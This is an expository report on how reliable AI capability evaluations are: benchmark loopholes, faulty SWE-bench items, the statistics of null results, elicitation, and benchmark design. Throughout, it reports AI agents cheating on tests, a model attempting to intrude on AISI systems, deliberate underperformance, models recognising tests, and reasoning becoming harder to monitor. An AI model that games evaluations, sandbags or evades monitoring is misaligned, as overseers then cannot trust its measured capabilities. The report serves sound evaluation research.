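Evaluators usually call this "cheating", generally without implying an intent to deceive. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. In late 2025 they reported on a search of CAISI's old test transcripts. A language model looked for suspicious behaviour, and people checked every successful case it found.

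On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, at least 0.3 per cent of runs succeeded through cheating. CAISI found three cases involving GPT-5 and one involving o3 in which the agents looked up published solutions online. Agents can do this even when a puzzle is newer than the model, so checking the training data would not catch it. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit known software flaws, at least 4.8 per cent of runs succeeded through cheating. Some of the tasks required the agent to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. Several models overloaded the server instead, and the marking program accepted that.

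The CVE-Bench successes were concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, where one model after another found the same loophole. Because the loophole is part of the task, rerunning the test reproduces the error. An evaluator might take consistent success across runs and models as a sign of reliability.

Attempts to cheat are far more common than successes. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it had examined attempted to cheat on hacking tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to the news site The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures, because the monitoring program may have missed some attempts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of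 no published result that cheating has inflated. This makes large errors in its published scores less likely, as long as reviewers can still recognise cheating.

Asking models about their cheating doesn't work well, since those in AISI's study described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning is only a partial substitute. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of cheating episodes, but it used different tasks and a different set of models. Evaluators therefore have to examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

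Another way to detect cheating is to make the task impossible, so that any pass must be a cheat. CAISI's *Background* describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI saw no such trend in its own tests, and attributes the differences between models largely to how their developers trained them.

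Some of the newest models rarely cheat, at least on ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, covers 25 scenarios. In late 2026, it showed agents cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A low rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to a dangerous-capability evaluation, which is often harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. In the same study, simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 88 per cent, from about 6.5 per cent of runs to under 1 per cent, without reducing the rate of honest success.

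When evaluators can't prevent cheating, they must decide how to count it, and their choice can greatly change the result. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours (interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. R&D World reports a third estimate of 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), obtained by discarding the affected runs. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

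Each rule for scoring a run in which the agent cheated has a bias. Counting the run as a failure may understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs in which METR's agent cheated would remove attempts at several of the long tasks, which were needed to show how far its ability extended.

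Cheating on a hacking test may itself be hacking. AISI once set a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker systems. A model that broke into the marking computer would not have shown the skill under test, but it would have shown another that is arguably more worrying. A pass-or-fail score would not properly record either fact.

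### Puzzles that test something else

A model can also solve an item exactly as intended without giving any evidence of the dangerous capability, as with the neural-network maze from the CSAW competition. Gekker and colleagues point to another CSAW puzzle, Urkel, in which the player navigates a tree made of hashes (short codes computed from data). This puzzle, too, tests general computer science.

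Suppose a quarter of the puzzles in a security test need only programming skill. A good programmer with no knowledge of security could then score 25 per cent. Adding puzzles from the same competition would not correct the error, because they would bring in the same mixture. Reviewing transcripts will not detect it either, since the model did nothing irregular. Somebody who knows security has to read the puzzles and judge what they require. Evaluators can then drop the unsuitable puzzles or report them separately.

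Difficulty ratings can mislead in a similar way. Evaluators sometimes rate a puzzle by how long the first human team took to solve it, which worked well for Cybench. But some code-breaking puzzles require a computer to try a huge number of keys, so a team may understand the solution quickly and then wait hours for the program to finish. Solving one of these puzzles shows less skill than its rating suggests, because much of the recorded time was spent waiting.

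### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Faulty items can lower a score as well as raise it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source projects. The model receives a description of each bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after engineers had checked the items, and used it to help track autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 because errors in the benchmark could both raise and lower them.

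OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In about a third of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name missing from the task description. In another fifth, they checked for features that the description left out. These tests reject correct work and so understate what a model can do. The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score at most 84 per cent. The leading score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

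Models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they could recall. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix from its identification number alone.

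The two faults made each other worse. When the tests required a detail that nobody could infer, a model that had memorised the original fix passed where a competent model without prior exposure failed. Higher scores therefore increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. By then, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories,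 as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Is an inflated score a safe mistake?

An inflated score is arguably a safer error than a deflated one, because a developer who overestimates a model's knowledge of biology adds unnecessary safeguards, while one who underestimates it may release a dangerous model. Shortcuts also make a low score more informative, because the model did badly despite the extra help.

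The reply doesn't cover tests that reject correct answers, and false alarms also do harm. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations may restrict useful models needlessly, and that people may then distrust the tests when a real danger appears. Inflation also distorts comparisons. As CAISI notes, loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. A developer might argue from similar scores that a new model is no more dangerous than one already on the market. If cheating raised the older model's score more, the inflation hides a real increase in danger.

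The reply fails most clearly when a developer uses the test to show that a safeguard has removed knowledge. The evidence is the fall in the score, and an inflated initial score can fall further. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, the weak filter lowered the score on the whole of WMDP-Bio by 11.6 points. About 5.3 of those points came from the shortcut questions, which other models could answer without reading the question. A safeguard that only made a model worse at multiple-choice tests could produce a similar fall and leave its knowledge intact.

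There is good evidence that the filtered models really did lose capability. Their scores also fell on the robust and cloze versions. To check whether the weak-filter model was just less familiar with the multiple-choice format, O'Brien and colleagues further trained both it and the unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap of roughly ten points between them remained.

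Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up, did slightly better than filtering on the robust multiple-choice questions, so a developer going by that result alone would have preferred it. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the protected models a little further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The circuit-broken models quickly began answering the questions again, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

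## What does it prove when a model fails the test?

An evaluator who tested the circuit-broken models only before their extra training would not have seen the dangerous capability, although the knowledge was still in the models. Such null results are harder to generalise than successes, because they are reassuring only if the model would also fail with other prompts, better tools, more attempts and users more skilled than the evaluators.

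### What zero successes rule out

The standard error is useless when a model never succeeds. After 300 failures in 300 trials, the estimated success rate is zero and so is its standard error, √(0 × 1 / 300), as if the evaluators had proved success impossible. Statisticians instead ask how high the true rate could be before such a run of failures became surprising. If the rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

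$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a test, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is about 1 per cent. If it fails all of 30 long agent tasks, the bound is nearly 10 per cent.

An upper bound on a model's success rate is less reassuring the more attempts people will make after release. If the success rate is 1 per cent, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluators' 300 failures therefore can't rule out a model that would very probably succeed at least once for an attacker who also made 300 attempts.

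### How far a null result should change a belief

An upper bound doesn't give the probability that a model is dangerous, because that also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change such a belief. Kaur works at the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company, and the paper counts harmful outputs, not successes at a task. It compares two hypotheses: the model produces harmful outputs at a higher rate $p_1$ (elevated risk) or at a lower rate $p_0$ (acceptable risk). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For $n$ independent prompts and no harmful output, it is

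$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

The new odds of elevated risk are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the odds start at one to one (a 50 per cent probability), halving them gives one to two (33 per cent). Kaur usually sets $p_0$ at half of $p_1$, because safety reports often claim that a new model has halved the rate of harm.

| Higher rate $p_1$ | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
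|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Rare harms need so many prompts because a clean result is likely under both hypotheses. A model that produces harmful outputs at a rate of 0.001 per cent has a 99.5 per cent chance of producing none in 520 prompts. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough to halve the odds at a rate of 0.1 per cent but far too few at 0.01 per cent. Kaur doesn't claim to know the true rate for any category of harm, and notes that nobody has measured most of these rates.

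The ratio also explains why the upper bound can sound more reassuring than it should. By the usual standard, 300 clean trials exclude a harmful-output rate of 1 per cent. But someone who initially thought rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent equally likely should still give the 1 per cent rate a probability of 18 per cent, because a rate of 0.5 per cent would often have produced some harmful outputs too.

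Comparing rates is poorly suited to many questions about dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model produces one harmful output in 520 prompts. A rate of 1 per cent would produce about five, so under Kaur's formula this result lowers the odds of the higher rate almost sevenfold. But if the output is a working attack that the model can reproduce, it shows that the model has the capability, whatever happened on the other 519 prompts. Kaur treats whether a model has a capability as a separate question, on which a null result from rare-event testing is almost no evidence, however many prompts the evaluators use.

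Both calculations also assume independent trials, but real prompts often come in families built from one template. The standard correction, which Kaur adopts, divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts provide as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to roughly 1.9 per cent. In the extreme case, if a missing tool made every trial fail, 300 failures would provide little more evidence than one.

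### Why some tests need few trials

A test can provide strong evidence with few trials if dangerous models usually give a different result from acceptable ones. Kaur shows this by replacing the two rates in the formula with the chances that a whole testing procedure draws out the harmful output from a dangerous model and from an acceptable one. Suppose an expert who adapts each request to the last reply succeeds with 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the expert fails with a model, the odds that it is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1 divided by 0.9). With a fixed set of prompts and a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results.

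A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a failed campaign strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If the expert also succeeds with 85 per cent of acceptable models, five failed campaigns lower the odds that the model is dangerous by less than one did in the earlier example. All these percentages are invented to show the arithmetic, and Kaur gives no estimate for any real procedure.

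An expert who sends a hundred requests, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial, because the requests depend on one another. A second trial has to start from scratch with a different person or random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method here, since counting each request separately would make a null result look much stronger than it is.

Evaluators also need evidence for the 90 per cent in the example. They can measure it with a positive control, a reference model that they know has the capability. If a procedure brings out the capability in only three of ten trials on the reference model, a new model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

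### Refusals can mask ability

Kaur's count gives the same clean result whether a model refuses a request or doesn't know the answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want developers to separate the two cases by reporting scores from before and after they apply safety measures. The first score estimates what someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model, and the second estimates what the released product will give its users.

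The same refusals can justify different decisions depending on how the model scored without safeguards. If the unprotected model also fails, a broken safeguard would do little harm. If it succeeds, safety depends on the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues would then allow at most a restricted online service, since users who had the model itself could retrain it to stop refusing. If a model complies with dangerous requests despite its safeguards but has no dangerous ability, releasing it may be acceptable, but the developer should fix the safeguards before building a more capable model.

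When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025, few gave scores both with and without safety measures. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safety measures in place. Meta wrote one sentence about weapons risks from Llama 3.1, without specifying which version it tested. The models in its "without guardrails" hacking tests still refused some requests. OpenAI did better with o1, publishing detailed comparisons of the two versions.

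Producing an unprotected version can take extra work. Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without the refusals. In that case, they have to build a "helpful-only" model for the tests.

By 2026, some developers were releasing the same model with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. For the previous version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases its risk judgements on Mythos. It concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon,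 but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The claim that the model could not replace these experts would have been much weaker if Anthropic had tested only Fable, whose safeguards block many of the relevant requests. Mythos still has some safeguards, so its refusal rate also matters when interpreting its scores.

### A result belongs to a whole system

Removing refusals is only part of elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. A user may give the model tools, let it check its work or put it in a better scaffold, so a result describes a whole system and not just the model inside it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write this as

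$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $B$ is the behaviour in use, $M$ the model, $S$ the scaffold and $C$ the context, including the users and the supervision. They imagine two medical services built on one model. The first passes on the model's immediate answer to a question about a drug interaction. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two services behave differently, and no test of the model alone could predict the difference.

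Scaffolds can also help some models more than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three leading models in four scaffolds, using 180 transcripts. One scaffold, which explicitly instructed the model to help users check its answers, raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. This was not a dangerous-capability test, and the scaffold was only a prompt, but the result is a reason not to assume that a scaffold developed for last year's model will show the full capabilities of this year's. If evaluators reuse the old scaffold and the new model fails, the scaffold may be the cause.

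Simple chat tests can be a poor guide to what agents will do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a short prompt in which a model is told that its company will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working at that company would have to notice one email among lunch plans, policy documents and office chat, work out what it meant, and then act through its tools. The paper is about what models tend to do and explicitly sets capability tests aside. On a capability test, the agent could appear more or less capable than the chatbot, because it has tools the chatbot lacks but has to find the relevant facts itself.

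More attempts also raise performance, as they did on *Humanity's First Exam*. Human help may have a similar effect. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on difficult software tasks, the model occasionally misread detailed instructions. A user who noticed the mistake could correct it and continue, while an automatic test would normally record a failure.

Elicitation takes time and access, which outside evaluators often lack. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Request limits can also leave evaluators with too few trials for a meaningful result. Black-box access only lets them send prompts and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's internal processing and train it further. A null result is stronger evidence after several weeks of white-box testing than after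 a few days of sending prompts, even if the reported score is the same.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform in use, and describes two kinds. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates how much a hostile person could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it more skilfully. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation addresses the possibility that ordinary inputs after release will produce dangerous performance that the test inputs did not. Both use the same techniques, such as better prompts, scaffolds and further training. But evaluators who match the skill of every likely attacker may still miss a model that behaves differently outside tests.

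### When a model recognises a test

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen cars switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) uses the case to show how a test can miss ordinary behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers built that mode deliberately, but a language model might learn to distinguish tests from real use without any developer intending it. It might then underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

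Recent models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This was not a capability test, and the figure doesn't show how often the model concluded it was being tested or whether the suspicion changed its behaviour.

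Anthropic's own measurement comes closer to the effect on behaviour. Its investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and another model judged whether any awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that there was such a connection in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction is crucial for a capability test, because a model that recognises a test might try harder, and its failure would then be better evidence of inability.

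Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In four other incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. These mistakes suggest that a model that held back whenever it suspected a test would sometimes hold back in real work too, where its users might notice.

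Some models can underperform on purpose. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found by late 2025 that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but had no evidence that any had done it spontaneously. These findings predate the strongest models of late 2026. Developers now consider the problem in their own assessments. For example, the weapons-risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

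### Can black-box testing exclude deliberate underperformance?

Black-box testing cannot exclude deliberate underperformance without further assumptions. A model with a dangerous capability could recognise the test items and answer every one exactly as a model without the capability would. Evaluators who see only prompts and outputs could not tell the two models apart, and adding items would not help if the capable model recognised those as well. In Kaur's formula, both models would have a success rate of zero during the test, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 for any number of trials and the odds of danger would not change. A positive control could even mislead evaluators, because a reference model that always does its best would make the test look more sensitive than it is.

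One reply is that this argument would count against any experiment. Nobody can test a drug on every future patient, so doctors who rely on trials assume that future patients will resemble those in the trial. The argument would also discredit successes, since a model might have memorised every answer. Demanding certainty would indeed make all testing pointless. But some models, unlike drugs, recognise when they are being tested, so the assumption that a model behaves the same way outside the test needs separate support.

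Some developers now state their assumptions and argue for them. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A model without such capabilities would struggle to deliberately underperform on many different tests without anyone noticing. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and awareness of being tested may be more common. Stating the assumption doesn't prove it, but it lets critics see which claim to challenge.

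Evaluators can also examine a model's written reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues say can help distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit. That evidence is getting weaker. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Reasoning that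 shows no sign of holding back is therefore less reassuring than it was with earlier models.

Training the model further on the task is another check. Rewarding correct answers pushes a model that holds back towards using what it knows. Extra training restored the circuit-broken models' answers, though nothing suggests they had been failing on purpose. When a score rises after extensive training, evaluators may not know whether they have uncovered an old skill or taught a new one. The distinction matters less for misuse if an attacker could train the model in the same way. If the score doesn't rise, the case that the model lacks the skill is stronger, but it still assumes that the training would have overcome any tendency to hold back.

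Evidence from a model's everyday work can support test results, or partly replace them when the tests are too easy. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not establish a bound. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends across earlier models and a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic.

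METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November also combined its own tests with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. METR (2026) thought this model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. A model that underperformed only in tests it recognised would probably show more of its ability in daily work, so the questionnaire and interview can help reveal underperformance that extra test items can't. But Anthropic supplied this information about its own model, and could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

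## How are tests built so that their results carry over to new prompts?

Evaluators can choose test items that make results a better guide to how a model will handle people's requests after release. Gekker and colleagues used their experience with hacking tests to list desirable properties of single items and of evaluation suites, which are sets of items meant to inform one decision. They published the list in March 2025 as practitioners' advice and left testing it experimentally to future work. Their company, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), has since departed from one of its own recommendations. Other researchers have tested parts of the advice.

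### Building a single item

A test item should set a realistic task even when it tests only a narrow skill, because realism reduces the gap between the test and a real attack. For its hacking tests, UK AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles, then built its own simulated networks because the puzzles were too simple and included little of the monitoring that real defenders use (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). The case for realism rests on such judgements, and Gekker and colleagues do not measure how much realism helps.

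Realistic tests take a lot of work to build and maintain. The AI Security Institute says that teams often rewrite extensive set-up code for each new hacking benchmark, and it has released a shared tool to reduce this work. Realistic tests can also stop working. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, no longer worked because the live websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured performance by 28 percentage points. Testers also have to contain the models, since Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* discusses several cases in which models under test acted outside their test environments and affected the real world.

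The item should also be absent from the model's training data, so that the test measures skill rather than recall. Evaluators can write a new item, which takes scarce expert time, or disguise an old one. Gekker and colleagues consider a disguise sufficient if recognising the old item would be harder than solving the disguised version. They admit this is difficult to establish in practice.

Evaluators should state how difficult an item is and work out every kind of output that would pass, to be confident that no route is easier than the intended one. Otherwise a pass doesn't show that the model has reached the stated level. This recommendation has the best support from later work. Zhu and colleagues call a task valid when the agents that can solve it are exactly those with the capability under test. They turned this and related standards into a checklist, applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks,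 and found invalid tasks in seven. In one set of airline customer-service tasks, 38 per cent were requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these, the marking program only checked that nothing had changed, so an agent that did nothing scored 38 per cent on the set, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, the test of exploiting known software flaws, and removed 33 percentage points of overestimation. Part of the repair came from trial runs, in which agents succeeded at one kind of attack so consistently that the researchers suspected a fault in the set-up and found one. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a later benchmark that follows the checklist, also describes trial runs that exposed shortcuts, which its designers then closed. These repairs make scores more accurate, but neither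 team measured whether the corrected scores better predicted performance on other tasks.

Making a test more realistic can make its difficulty harder to know. In 2024, Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommended that every item have a known solution. The company's newer suite, *FrontierCyber*, instead tests models on real software and devices with no planted weaknesses, so nobody knows the solution or the difficulty beforehand. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as how closely security researchers have already examined the system, then revises the estimate after seeing how models perform. Because any one estimate may be wrong, it draws conclusions about a model only from the whole suite.

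Pass-or-fail marking doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. A model that gets 90 per cent of a procedure right and fails at the last step scores zero, though a user might have been able to supply that step. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend checkpoints along the way. Evaluators can score Cybench's hacking puzzles on complete solutions if they are concerned about models acting alone, or on sub-tasks if they are concerned about models helping people. Checkpoints are easiest to set when evaluators know the route to the solution. In *FrontierCyber*, the model finds its own route, so Irregular places hidden markers in the system to record partial progress and has experts review attempts where the markers are inconclusive.

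### Randomised items

Evaluators can generate many versions of a test item with different details, such as names or numbers. A model that solves the item only because it recognises one of those details should fail when that detail changes. For example, a school problem about the speed of a train could use a new distance and time for each test. However, Gekker and colleagues warn that models may be able to "deconstruct" the randomisation. A model that remembers the method for the train problem can insert any numbers, so testing it on a hundred versions would reveal little more than testing it on one. Evaluators therefore need to check how much the changes affect performance.

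In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) made such a check on 16 hacking puzzles from two public collections. They wrote software that rewrote each puzzle's code without changing what the code did. This gave 24 versions of each puzzle, including the original, all solvable by the same basic method. They ran 13 model configurations five times on every version, which gave 1,040 attempts for each kind of change across the 16 puzzles.

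| Version of the code | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables and functions | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| The same additions, with new names | 55.7% |
| Scrambled by a separate program | 28.4% |

The models evidently didn't depend on familiar names. Gekker and colleagues suggested that misleading names might greatly impair a model, but the new names were mostly random, so the experiment did not fully test that idea. The models may also have remembered the solutions, because every version kept the original method. Honarvar and colleagues chose puzzles that leading models could already solve, so the results provide little evidence about harder ones.

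The lower scores are harder to interpret because in 97.9 per cent of failures the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, the units in which models process text. Only 1.1 per cent of failures came from repeated wrong answers. The heavier changes made the puzzles more laborious, and the models used tools nearly twice as much when all four additions were included. An attacker willing to pay for longer runs might do much better than 64 per cent. Newer models might too, since the ones in this study date from 2025.

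Versions that look equivalent to their designer can differ greatly in difficulty. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of people who work with AI, also argues on theoretical grounds that a change that doesn't matter to people may matter to a model, so designers have to measure each generated version separately. That removes much of the saving from generating items automatically.

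Randomisation works more smoothly in fields with formal rules for building problems, such as mathematics. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes mathematics tests generated from a random seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices. Reusing a seed reproduces the test exactly, and changing it generates a new test. Model scores stayed stable from seed to seed. Questions about laboratory technique can't be built from formal rules in this way, so experts would probably have to write and check the variations.

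### Building a whole suite

A test suite should cover the different forms of a capability. For finding software vulnerabilities, Gekker and colleagues would vary the type of vulnerability, the setting of the attack and the programming language. Coverage matters because models progress unevenly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is relatively weak at evasion. Full coverage is impossible, because even one class of vulnerability contains too many distinct cases, but evaluators can state what they have left out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, recommends mapping what a test can and cannot measure. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a dangerous-capability evaluation of 12 commercial models, listing long autonomous tasks and physical-world execution among the things it doesn't cover.

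Some items should also test nearly the same skill, so that an odd result on one of them stands out. Every item is built on assumptions about how a model will approach it, so a capable model may fail for an irrelevant reason and a weak one may succeed by luck. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the theory behind this overlap, which is that measures of one capability should share a common signal, apart from the errors peculiar to each. However, each item used for overlap leaves one fewer for coverage. Overlap also fails if all the items share the same hidden assumption, since their results will then be consistent but wrong.

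Gekker and colleagues usually prefer items of varied difficulty, including some below the level that evaluators consider dangerous. If every item is too hard, two models may both score zero even though one is much closer to that level. A test whose items are all too easy soon becomes saturated, meaning that the best models all score so high that it can't separate them. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some recent models had mostly saturated its single-task tests, even those rated hard. Keller and colleagues found that science question writers' ratings can also be poor guides to how difficult the questions are for models. Jin and colleagues instead estimate difficulty from the models' answers, using a version of the standard statistical model from psychological testing, and they report a standard error for each model's knowledge score.

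Gekker and colleagues leave open the central question of how evaluators can know that a suite has enough "similar enough" items that a model which fails them all would very probably fail the rest. The rule that $n$ failures put the success rate below about $3/n$ applies only if the items are independent and drawn from the population that matters. Adding more versions of the same items helps less than their number suggests. Honarvar and colleagues' 16 families contain 384 versions. If results within a family had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the usual correction would make the 384 versions equivalent to about 31 independent items, and even those would represent only puzzles like the original 16. Zhu, Honarvar and their colleagues each tested part of the guidelines, but neither team tested whether suites that follow them predict results on untested tasks better than suites that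 don't.

### Common weaknesses in 445 benchmarks

Most published benchmarks fall short of such standards. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, focusing on construct validity. They made eight recommendations and, for most of them, counted how often related practices appeared in the benchmarks.

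| Recommendation | Practice in the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested |
| Measure only that | 21.1% required special answer formats, which can be hard in themselves |
| Choose representative items | 27.0% used convenience sampling, and 17.1% sampled at random for at least some items |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 38.2% reused earlier benchmarks or human exams |
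| Prepare for contamination | No count |
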